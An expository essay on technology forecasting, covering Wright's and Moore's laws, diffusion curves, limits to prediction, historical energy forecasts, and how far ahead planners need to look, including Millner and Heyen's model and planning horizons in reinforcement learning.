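Moore's law predicts progress from the passage of time alone. Theodore Wright proposed an older rule for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. People usually explain this as learning by doing.

The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If Moore's law is right, the government can wait and buy them cheaply later, but if Wright's law is right, waiting delays the fall in price, because early buyers pay for the manufacturing experience that makes panels cheaper for everyone.

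Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and other rules on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A third rule, which uses only the amount produced in the current year, was only slightly worse over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that large factories, as well as accumulated experience, lower costs.

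The near-tie has a simple explanation, which the researcher Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier. Suppose a product's cost falls at a steady rate a while its cumulative production grows at a steady rate g. Then

cost ∝ e^(−at) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−a/g)

The last expression is Wright's law. If a = 0.10 and g = 0.25, each doubling of production goes with a 24% fall in cost. Both laws then fit the data equally well, and no amount of such data can show which one is the cause. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

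Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the two laws again with the random-walk method. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. The comparison may overstate even this small advantage, because Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, and using it to predict the cost in a given year also requires a forecast of production.

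To tell the laws apart, researchers need a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons whether or not they had become cheaper. According to RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law*, they found that growing production accounted for about half of the fall in costs, and other factors that changed over time accounted for the rest. This suggests that subsidies can speed up a trend, though costs would fall somewhat without them. Wartime production was unusual, so the split may be different for solar panels.

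Adding data can make technology forecasts worse, although Farmer and Lafond plausibly expect data on production, research spending and patents to improve them eventually. Nagy and colleagues had to drop a rule that combined time with production because it fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors in predicting later ones. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of whether the best available level of a capability would advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about the products on sale to four measures of past advances made the rankings less accurate in most of the 19 years tested. The forecasts that gave high probabilities were also overconfident.

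### From cost to use

A forecast of solar module prices leaves out much of the cost of solar electricity. The costs of installation and other equipment had fallen more slowly than the cost of modules, but Farmer and Lafond had no consistent historical data on them. They expected storage to matter more as solar supplied a larger share of energy. It is also not possible to tell from a falling price alone how many people will buy the technology.

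They also extended the trend in solar energy's growth, which suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error estimates for this projection and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend. Growth in use must eventually slow, since no technology can supply more than the whole market.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work at Oxford on the statistics of cost and performance trends and proposes further research. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a method for forecasting how widely a technology will be used. It uses data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The use of these technologies followed an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling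 off. In tests on past data, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome decades later, even when they were made after only 5% of the technology's spread.

That is impressive accuracy for so long a horizon, but the sample again includes only mature technologies, so it leaves out any that stalled early and disappeared. A forecaster who uses the method on something new has to assume that the invention will catch on, which may be the most uncertain part of the forecast.

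The forecast range is very wide even for solar power, which has clearly caught on. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect solar to supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. Their 90% range runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, or from about a fifth of today's useful energy to more than three times as much. The simple extrapolation had given roughly the lower share for 2027.

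Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are patterns in past data and do not cause anything. Used carelessly, they can make a politically contested change look inevitable. A government can change the curve by slowing permits for solar farms or by paying for new power lines.

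## Why consequences are harder to foresee than technical progress

Forecasters can extend a cost trend without knowing which inventions will keep it going. Nobody has a comparable trend for what a technology will do to towns, wages or the air. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of old energy forecasts, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) quote David Bella's explanation that people can change the environment one thing at a time while understanding only a small part of it, but to foresee the consequences they have to work out the combined effect of many changes. The suburbs that followed the car, for example, also depended on mortgages, road building and later inventions.

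### Small errors that grow

Suppose a weather forecaster measures today's conditions with a small error, and the error doubles every two days. If the forecast stays useful until the error is 1,000 times its starting size, it lasts for

h = 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds about 6.6 days (2 × log₂(10)) to the forecast, so a forecaster who wants 40 days instead of 20 needs instruments about 1,000 times as accurate.

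In this example better instruments always extend the forecast, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some systems can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however good the measurements. Weather has structure at every size, from storms a thousand kilometres across to gusts around a building, and errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. A finer network of instruments removes the errors at one scale, but errors at the next scale down soon grow to replace them. If, for illustration, the first refinement adds six days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain of 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 days. The argument depends on small motions carrying enough energy to disturb large ones; if they carry little, better measurements keep extending the forecast.

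Nobody has shown that societies behave like the weather in this respect. A close vote can have large effects, but measured errors in forecasts of human affairs tend to grow more slowly than by repeated doubling. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* compares statistical predictions with the results of social programmes over up to 20 years. The noise in the predictions grew gradually and in a roughly straight line, although the analysis could easily have missed a curve.

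Averages may also be predictable when the exact path is not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on 14 July 2040, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than that January because the sun will be higher. Climate projections rest on similar reasoning, since extra greenhouse gases trap heat whichever storms occur. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared past climate projections, some from the 1970s, with the warming that followed. Most had been close, particularly once the researchers adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

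Climate modellers could calculate how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of greenhouse gas, but they had to guess how much people would emit. When Craig and colleagues wrote in 2002, the estimated uncertainty about future emissions was larger than the uncertainty about how much warming each unit of emissions would cause.

Averages are less useful for predicting events that happen only once. A transport ministry can estimate next year's road deaths without knowing who will crash, because there are many drivers. But there is no similar average for predicting which of two rival technologies will become the world standard.

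### What nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some forecasts are impossible in principle. He made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found the laws of history. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will only later come to know.
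3. So nobody can predict the future course of history by those methods.

The second step is the important one. If a physicist in 1890 had been able to state the theory of relativity as a prediction, she would have discovered it before Einstein did.

This rules out only reasoned predictions of what a discovery will contain and of anything that depends on those contents. A forecaster can still predict that discoveries of a certain kind will keep coming. For example, people could project the prices of memory chips without knowing the future designs. People can also work out what would follow from a cheap malaria vaccine without knowing how to make one. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

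Physical limits can be predicted too. In the 1970s a group of physicists used the laws of thermodynamics to study how much energy various tasks really require. They found that large savings were possible, without having to name the inventions that would achieve them.

Popper's argument is more of a problem for predicting consequences than for predicting cost trends, because a consequence may depend on a single discovery, while a cost trend sums up so many that it matters little which ones occur. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England could either burn its coal quickly and enjoy a brief glory, or burn it slowly and fade. Geologists had given him good figures for the coal, but the discovery of oil, along with other new technology, proved him wrong.

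*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model of the world economy, had a similar problem. It treated resources as fixed stocks, so the model economy was bound to fail as they ran out. When critics added innovation and substitution, the model no longer tended to collapse. The criticism was fair, but Popper's argument applies to the critics too, because assuming that a substitute will arrive in time means forecasting future knowledge.

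At the start of the twentieth century, H. G. Wells tried to foresee how it would unfold. Cars already existed, but nobody had flown a powered aeroplane. Craig and colleagues credit him with foreseeing motorways and the age of the car. He thought aircraft might play a marginal role by the end of the century, but they were fighting in a world war within about a dozen years. One writer's record is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people can foresee the effects of existing inventions better than those of future ones.

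*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, written after the early results of a forecasting tournament, leans towards Popper's view and draws a broader conclusion, suggesting that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't follow from Popper's argument. The nuclear experts of 1988 and 1997 are a counterexample, because they were predicting what governments would do with a weapon that physicists already understood.

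### How people respond

People, unlike planets, change their behaviour in response to forecasts. They also change it in response to events that the forecasters left out. US energy use is a well-documented case. Craig and colleagues compared several forecasts for 2000 with the 103 exajoules (EJ, a unit of energy) that the country used.

| Forecast | Method | Energy use in 2000 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
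| *Resources in America's Future*, 1963 | Economic trends and engineering | 141 EJ | 37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Past growth continued | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Revised official forecast, 1975 | Past growth, with higher prices and new policies | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 EJ | 63% |

For several decades before 1973, energy use rose in step with the economy. Dupree and West, who made the last official forecast before the oil embargo, assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year. Arab oil producers then imposed the embargo, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Americans responded by using energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer rose in step with the economy. Its actual growth up to 2000, calculated by working backwards from the forecast, averaged only a little over 1% a year.

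Knowing future prices would not have been enough to forecast energy use accurately. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out close to the real ones, but they still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Sanstad and colleagues, whose work Craig and colleagues discuss, found that models of this type give the right energy use for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. Their explanation is that the models couldn't represent the new technology that the economy itself would produce.

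The oldest forecast in the table was the closest, partly by luck. Its forecasters expected too little growth in the 1960s and too much after the embargo. These errors cancelled out in 1980, so the forecast would have looked excellent that year, but by 2000 it was more than a third too high.

In 1976, Amory Lovins argued for a future based on efficiency and renewable energy. His scenario got total energy use in 2000 almost exactly right, but it had renewables supplying 26% of energy and nuclear power none, when the actual shares were 7% and 22%. It also had energy use falling by the end of the century, but use grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s.

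Some analysts anticipated the slowdown by asking what people used the energy for. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so demand from new buyers was running out. This was central to the California Energy Commission's correct prediction that growth in electricity use would slow. Lawmakers later used the analysis in efficiency rules, which lowered demand further, so the forecast contributed to the slowdown it predicted. Utilities cancelled many planned power stations.

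A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a government responds to a warning of fuel shortages by cutting consumption, the shortage may never come and the warning will look mistaken. Craig and colleagues reasonably count such a forecast as a success. But a forecaster who claims to have prevented a disaster needs evidence that somebody acted differently because of the forecast. In interviews with energy experts, for example, researchers found that some of the 1970s studies had influenced policy.

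A forecast's influence can also do harm. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast, designed to help sell nuclear plants, that electricity demand would grow rapidly. Utilities subsidised the early orders, often with government help. Demand growth slowed after the oil shocks, nuclear costs didn't fall as promised, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

### Long chains of events

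Consequences usually depend on more steps than technical progress does. Someone who predicted in 1910 that cars would empty the shops in town centres was really predicting five things. Cars would become reliable, ordinary families would be able to afford them, governments would build the roads, developers would build shops outside town, and shoppers would prefer those shops. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is

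0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The first two steps, which are about the machine and its price, have a 64% chance between them.

Small errors in estimating each step compound along a chain of events. If each of five steps has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 59% chance, but at 70% per step it has only a 17% chance. Few forecasters could reliably tell a 70% chance from a 90% one for an event decades away.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of one particular route, but town centres can lose their shops in other ways. If there are three independent routes, each with a 33% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 70%. There is therefore reason to doubt both a detailed story about the distant future and the assumption that nothing much will change.

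The Californian power cuts of 2000 and 2001 came from an unexpected combination of conditions. The energy commission's demand forecasts since 1988 had generally been within 5% of the actual peak, and more often too high than too low, though many people blamed it for failing to foresee the growth in demand. According to Craig and colleagues, six conditions coincided, including a dry winter that cut hydroelectric power from neighbouring states, a large number of power stations out of action at once, and loopholes in the market rules that suppliers could exploit. An analyst could probably have listed each condition in advance, but six conditions that may or may not hold give 64 possible combinations, and virtually nobody in the market was preparing for this one.

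Forecasters can avoid having to predict the early steps by assuming they have happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees and three other groups. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. When the researchers asked experts to suppose rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, their forecasts rose to around 4%. Even with AI's capabilities given, the experts had to guess how firms, workers and governments would respond, and nobody can check their forecasts yet.

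### Forecasting what an action will change

Someone choosing a policy needs to know the difference between what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't, but they will only ever observe one of the two.

Predicting the effect of an action can be much harder than making an ordinary forecast. Suppose average income in a district will be $1,000 without a training programme and $1,030 with it. A forecaster who is typically wrong by $50 on each figure, independently, will typically be wrong by about $71 on the difference, which is more than twice the size of the effect. The task is easier if both forecasts share the same errors. An unforeseen drought, for example, would lower both figures by a similar amount and leave the difference almost unchanged.

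David Rhys Bernard, an economist, tested how well people forecast such differences. He used seven randomised trials, in which researchers offer a programme to people chosen by lot and compare them with the rest. According to Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal with a later progress report, forecasters saw only early results, typically from two years after the start, and had to predict the results at five to ten years, which Bernard was due to receive soon afterwards. Predicting a ten-year result was therefore much like forecasting eight years ahead, but he could score the prediction without that wait.

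The study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including academics, lay people and forecasters with strong track records. The academics and experienced forecasters did better than the lay people. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on a score that covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought likely. Their best guesses were no more accurate than the academics', so their advantage was in judging how wrong they might be. All three groups were overconfident.

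Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Averaging people's forecasts helped, but giving them advice on forecasting or more detail about the programme and its setting did not. The comparison between the two groups needs some caution because Bernard recruited fewer experienced forecasters than the 30 hoped for.

Larger collections of forecasts are slightly more encouraging. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis found that 65% of academics correctly chose which of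 two policies would work better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the improvement is too small to justify relying on one expert.

People can also be too optimistic about the long-run effects of a programme that works. *Long Run Effects of Aid*, by Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, revisits a community development programme in Sierra Leone 11 years after its launch. It finds large and lasting gains in local public goods and market activity, and modest benefits for local institutions, but local policymakers had expected more than the programme achieved.

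Planners can allow for unreliable forecasts by giving distant predictions less weight. Rethink Priorities uses a model by Duncan Webb that does this. In a simple version, the planner starts by assuming that a programme has no effect on average, and then moves part of the way towards the forecast:

best estimate = forecast effect × V ÷ (V + N)

V is how much the true effects of such programmes vary, and N is the noise in the forecast. If N starts near zero and grows by a tenth of V each year, the forecast gets a weight of 67% at 5 years, 33% at 20 and 9% at 100. A predicted benefit a century away would then need to be more than seven times as large as one five years away to count for as much. If the noise grew much faster, even very large predicted benefits could count for less than modest ones nearer the present.

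Nobody knows whether the noise keeps growing at the same rate beyond the 20 years in the data, or whether results from local programmes apply to technologies that change whole economies. There is especially little data on forecasts of rare disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but this is weak evidence, because if attacks occur independently and 2.75 is the right average, about a quarter of decades would still have one attack or none.

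### Effects that nobody can trace

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee only a tiny part of what their actions cause. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road delays several people by a few seconds. That delay may change when a couple conceive a child, and therefore which child is born. The child's descendants will then affect the world for centuries. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, the driver has almost no idea whether stopping was right. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

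One reply is that most effects fade. If each year there is a 5% chance that some other event will wipe out the difference an action made, that difference has about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, but only an 8% chance of surviving for fifty. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks whether the future's importance grows faster than people's ability to predictably influence it shrinks. But fading doesn't fully answer Lenman, because the gains in Sierra Leone had lasted for 11 years, and a change in who is born may never fade.

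Another reply is that effects nobody can foresee cancel out in expectation. As far as anyone can tell, stopping and driving on are equally likely to lead to the birth of a future tyrant, so the driver can ignore that possibility and consider the person waiting at the kerb.

In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases like the driver's, but not for all cases. Sometimes people have specific reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, but no good way to weigh them against each other. Saving children's lives, for example, may affect the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. The reasons on each side are not symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

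Most decisions about major technologies are of the kind that worried Greaves. A government deciding in 1920 whether to build roads for cars had reason to expect better access to work, more deaths in collisions, and towns that would be hard to rebuild around anything other than cars. It could not treat those effects as equally likely to go either way. Nor could it expect them to fade, because roads and suburbs last for generations.

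## How far ahead a decision needs to see

A government that built roads in 1920 had less need to know what towns would look like in 1970 if it could cheaply widen or close those roads as it learned more. Millner and Heyen's model makes this precise by calculating the value of forecasts at each horizon.

### A planner who can change course

The planner could be a firm that makes batteries. Each year it chooses how many to produce, X. The best quantity for that year, θ, depends on a price the firm doesn't know when it chooses. Its loss for the year is

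loss = ½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − last year's X)²

The firm loses money when it misses the best quantity and when it changes its output. The number α sets how expensive changes are. When α is 1, changing output by ten units costs as much as missing the best quantity by ten.

Because the formula squares the change in output, a sudden change costs far more than a gradual one of the same size. A firm can make a few more batteries by paying for overtime, but a large increase means hiring staff and buying machines. Raising output by ten units in one year costs 50α, while raising it by two units a year for five years costs 10α in total. Early warning therefore saves money, so long-range forecasts seem valuable.

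The firm adds up its losses over all future years, giving each year β times the weight of the year before. With β = 0.95, a loss next year counts 95% as much as the same loss now.

At the end of each year, the firm receives a new forecast of the best quantity for each future year. A forecast with horizon h has precision τ_h, which is one divided by its average squared error. The forecast for 2040 made at the end of 2030 has precision τ₁₀, and the one made at the end of 2039 has precision τ₁. The firm combines all the forecasts it has received for a given year, and the precision of the combined forecast is the sum of their precisions.

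Millner and Heyen found the best rule for choosing output:

new X = a × (old X) + b₀ × (best guess for this year) + b₁ × (best guess for next year) + …

The weight on conditions k years ahead is b_k = (a/α)(aβ)^k, and a depends only on α and β:

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] ÷ (2αβ)

The weights add up to one. With β = 0.95 they are:

| Weight on | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's output | 39% | 62% |
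| This year's conditions | 39% | 16% |
| Next year's conditions | 14% | 9% |
| Conditions two years ahead | 5% | 5% |
| Everything later | 3% | 8% |

As change gets more expensive, the firm gives relatively more weight to the distant future, but it also adjusts less. Millner and Heyen already consider α = 3 a large cost, because a planner facing it follows less than 10% of the variation in conditions.

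### What a forecast is worth at each horizon

Suppose the forecasts are so imprecise that each adds only a little to what the firm already believes. The value of a small amount of extra precision at horizon h, compared with the same amount at a horizon of one year, is then

R(h) = (β/φ)^(h−1) × [1 − (a²β)^h] ÷ [1 − a²β]

The factor β reduces this value for distant years, because later savings count for less. The number φ describes how quickly the firm's existing knowledge declines for more distant years. If φ is 1, the firm already knows as much about distant years as about near ones, and the lower φ is, the less it knows about distant years and the more a forecast of them teaches it. The term in square brackets reflects the benefit of early warning, since a forecast that arrives ten years ahead can improve every decision made in the meantime.

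The table applies the formula with φ = 1 and gives the horizon, in years, at which extra precision is worth most.

| Cost of change | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| α = 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| α = 20 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Even a very inflexible and patient planner benefits most from forecasts less than ten years ahead. A very impatient planner benefits most from next year's forecast, however inflexible that planner is. Millner and Heyen show in their *Online Appendix* that, with φ = 1, this happens when β is below about 0.62.

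The answer is very different when the distant future is much more uncertain than the near future. If φ is lower than β, R(h) keeps rising as the horizon lengthens. With β = 0.95, φ = 0.9 and α = 4, extra precision 20 years ahead is worth 4.4 times as much as extra precision one year ahead. This seems to support the common view that people most need forecasts of whatever they know least about.

### Why short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones

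R(h) values each forecast as if the firm would get no other good ones. But a firm that receives a forecast for 2040 in 2030 will receive better ones as 2040 approaches. The full formula takes this into account. The total cost of uncertainty to the firm is

½b₀ × the sum over t and k of β^t × (aβ)^(2k) ÷ (λ_(t+k) + τ_(k+1) + … + τ_(k+t))

Here t is the number of years until some future decision, starting at 1, and k is the number of years beyond that decision the firm will then be looking, starting at 0. The denominator is the precision of what the firm will believe about year t+k when it makes the decision. This is λ_(t+k), the precision of what it believes about that year today, plus the precision of every forecast about that year it will have received by then. The value of better forecasts is the amount by which they reduce the formula's total.

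Suppose the firm's current belief about 2040 has a precision of 1, so its average squared error is 1. A ten-year forecast, also with a precision of 1, would cut that error to 0.5. But if the firm can expect a one-year forecast with a precision of 9 at the end of 2039, the ten-year forecast is almost worthless for setting 2040 output, because it would only cut the error at that point from 0.1 to 0.091.

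It can still help the firm prepare in the years before 2040, but the factor (aβ)^(2k) makes this benefit small. With β = 0.95 and α = 4, uncertainty about conditions five years ahead costs the firm only 0.5% as much as equal uncertainty about the present, because the firm will have several chances to adjust before those conditions arrive.

To compare horizons fairly, Millner and Heyen gave the planner a fixed total amount of forecast precision to divide across horizons. When β = 0.95 and this total equals the precision of the planner's existing belief about the present, the planner puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. This holds even when φ is below β, the case in which R(h) favoured the distant future. Horizons beyond ten periods get very little, even when change is very expensive.

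*Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives a practical example. The head of a relief organisation hears on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the US coast on Friday, but not where. She can send supplies towards the likeliest place and redirect them as each new forecast arrives. Between 1970 and 2015, forecasts of hurricane paths improved at every horizon, especially the longer ones. But for a planner with α of 1 or less, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements in short-range forecasts. Improvements beyond 48 hours became important only when α was above 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours supplied less than 15% of the gain.

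Short-range forecasts are also often cheaper to improve. Meteorologists can improve them by measuring today's weather more accurately, whereas better long-range forecasts may require a scientific advance. Millner and Heyen reasonably conclude that funders should ask which decisions a longer forecast would change before paying for it.

### How long is a period?

A period in the model is the time between one set of forecasts and the next, so its length depends on the planner, who can act in every period. Four periods are two days for the relief organisation, which gets a new forecast every 12 hours, and four years for the battery firm. For a government that reviews its energy policy every five years, four periods are 20 years.

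So the finding means that people seldom need to look many revisions ahead, not that they can ignore everything more than a few years away. An institution can therefore depend less on long-range forecasts by revising its plans more often, as long as it gets fresh information each time.

The result also depends on the forecasts being reasonably informative compared with what the planner already believes. Millner and Heyen repeated the calculation after making existing beliefs 50 times as precise relative to the forecasts as they were in the main case. Later forecasts then did less to replace earlier ones, and when φ was below β, the planner moved more of the precision to distant horizons. They consider such weak forecasts unrealistic because people's beliefs about the future usually come from forecasts. This is plausible for the weather. For a new technology, beliefs and forecasts may both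 be poor, but the result could still apply because it depends on how precise they are relative to each other.

### Technology decisions that don't fit the model

In the model the firm can always change its output, at a cost, but many technology decisions can't be changed later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts plans that people can keep adjusting with those of farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch two months later. Similarly, once builders had finished boring the Channel Tunnel, an accurate forecast of the next year's traffic couldn't help them choose its size. The same is true of a dam, or of the width between the rails on a new railway.

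For these decisions, the planner needs a forecast that reaches from the day of the decision to the years when the results matter. If a power station takes ten years to build, only forecasts that look at least ten years ahead can help decide its size. In such cases, it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. Most projects involve both kinds of decision. The tunnel's owners could change ticket prices and the number of trains every year, so good short-run forecasts helped them run it, but those forecasts came too late to help decide whether to build it.

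The model also treats conditions in different years as unrelated, so an unusually high battery price in 2031 would not help the firm predict conditions in 2032. Millner and Heyen assume this so that each forecast is about only one year. Otherwise, they could not separate the value of short-run forecasts from that of long-run ones. Shocks to technology costs tend to last, so the assumption does not fit them.

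When a technology has a strong trend, it isn't clear whether short-run or long-run forecasts become more valuable. A good forecast for next year would also contain information about later years, which would make short-run forecasts more useful. But a firm eventually has to adjust fully to a permanent change, and early warning would let it spread a large adjustment over many years, which would make long-run forecasts more useful. The model can't be used to determine which effect is larger, so planners should be careful about applying its exact numbers to such a technology.

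A third assumption is that the planner doesn't affect conditions. A small battery firm can't change the world price of batteries, but a government that subsidises solar panels may change their future price by increasing production. Millner and Heyen similarly think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world as a whole deciding how much to emit. A government that sets a technical standard or pays for the first large factories can't simply wait to see what happens, because its actions now partly determine the conditions it will later have to adapt to.

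The formula also leaves out disasters and treats errors in either direction as equally costly, so that making ten batteries too many costs the firm as much as making ten too few. At a chemical plant, having one safety valve too few is much worse than having one too many. Long-range warning of a rare accident could be very valuable there, even if managers can adjust everything else from year to year.

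### When later forecasts make no difference

In Millner and Heyen's model, the weight on distant conditions shrinks but never reaches zero. Some other decisions have a definite cut-off, and nothing anyone could learn about conditions after it would change the best choice today. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things such as warehouses and factories, call this cut-off a planning horizon.

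Suppose a shop sells batteries. Each delivery costs $100, whatever its size, and storing one battery for a month costs $1. The shop expects to sell 50 batteries in January, 60 in February and 120 in March. It receives deliveries at the start of each month and must always have enough stock to meet demand. How many batteries should it order in January?

Storing March's 120 batteries for even one month would cost $120, while a new delivery in March costs $100, so the shop should always take a delivery in March. That delivery can also supply any later month more cheaply than the January delivery could, because the batteries would spend less time in storage.

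This leaves only January and February. Ordering 110 batteries in January means storing 60 of them for a month, which costs $60. A separate delivery in February would cost $100. The best January order is therefore 110, whether the shop sells no batteries in April or 10,000, so even a perfect April forecast would not improve it. The March forecast can be rough, because any figure above 100 leads to the same order.

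Now suppose the shop expects to sell only 30 batteries in March and will close at the end of April. A March delivery is no longer certain to be worthwhile, and the January order depends on April:

| April sales | Cheapest set of deliveries | January order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in January for everything | 140 | $220 |
| 20 | January, then February for the rest | 50 | $270 |
| 40 | January for two months, then March | 110 | $300 |
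| 80 | January for three months, then April | 140 | $320 |

The forecast for April has become essential, and its effect is hard to guess. As expected April sales rise, the best January order falls from 140 to 50 and then climbs back to 140. The two shops have the same costs and differ only in how many batteries they expect to sell in March. How far ahead to forecast therefore depends on the particular decision, and no general rule about months or years would work for both shops.

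The first shop can ignore April because it will have to make a fresh start in March anyway. Technology planners can look for similar points. If a phone company will have to replace its transmitters in 2032 whatever it buys now, it can choose this year's equipment without forecasting demand in 2040. This works only if the fresh start is complete. If today's purchase also fixes where the masts stand, and the company will keep those sites after 2032, demand in 2040 still matters. The shop is also assumed to know its costs and its sales for the near months. If those sales were uncertain, the cut-off could move or disappear.

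### Looking less far ahead with a poor model

Looking further ahead can be harmful if the planner acts on a wrong model of the world, whereas in the cases so far it has at worst been useless. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied this for computer programs that learn from limited data.

They used Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a series of choices. The program is always in one of several situations and chooses an action in each. The action brings a reward and moves the program to another situation, with certain probabilities. A complete set of choices, one for each situation, is a policy. The program looks for the policy with the highest total reward, counting a reward k steps ahead at γ^k times its value. The weights add up to

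1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This sum is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts.

Jiang and colleagues separated two uses of γ. One value sets how much future rewards count when someone judges the results, and the program plans with the other. If the program has the true probabilities, the two values should be the same, although looking less far ahead could save computing time. In practice, the program has to estimate them from a limited number of observations.

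The program can overfit, which means it treats accidents in the data as real patterns. If γ is zero, the immediate rewards are known and no rewards are tied, only one policy could be best. The program doesn't need the probabilities to find it, so errors in them don't affect the choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the probabilities. A problem with ten situations and two actions has 1,024 policies, and Jiang and colleagues' proof implies that at least 256 of them could be best once γ is high enough.

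The more policies there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one will look good by chance. Suppose a firm compares investment plans that are all equally good, and its estimates of their profits are typically wrong by $1 million, independently of each other. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about $0.6 million better than it is if the firm compares two plans, and about $3.2 million better if it compares 1,000. Even if one of the 1,000 really were $1 million better than the rest, the firm could easily choose another whose profits it had overestimated.

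Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a program can lose by planning with estimated probabilities. If L is the effective horizon it plans with and L* is the one that really counts, their limit becomes

loss ≤ R(L* − L) + 2RL² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) ÷ 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and N the number of policies that could be best. The program has n observations of each action in each situation, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The R(L* − L) term is the loss from ignoring rewards that matter, and it is zero when the program plans as far ahead as it should. The rest is the loss from using a poor model, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. A middle value of L therefore usually gives the lowest limit, and that value rises with more data.

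The formula is useful for showing this pattern but not for choosing a horizon. With ten situations, two actions and δ at 5%, it would take roughly 10,000 observations of each action in each situation before the limit favoured looking even ten steps ahead. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) calls such limits loose because they ignore the structure of the problem.

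### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten situations, with random probabilities. They judged the results with γ at 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

For each problem they created many data sets by letting a program act at random in runs of ten steps. The smallest data sets contained five runs, or about 2.5 observations of each action in each situation on average, and the largest contained 50 runs, or about 25 observations. A planner estimated the rewards and probabilities from each data set, found the best policy for each of several values of γ, and then used those policies in the original problem.

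The policies did best when the planner used a discount factor γ below 0.99, even though they were evaluated at 0.99. They did worse when the planner looked either too far ahead or not far enough. The best γ tended to rise with more data. In a related test, a longer horizon always improved the results predicted by the planner's own estimated model, so checking a long-range plan only against that model would not have revealed a problem.

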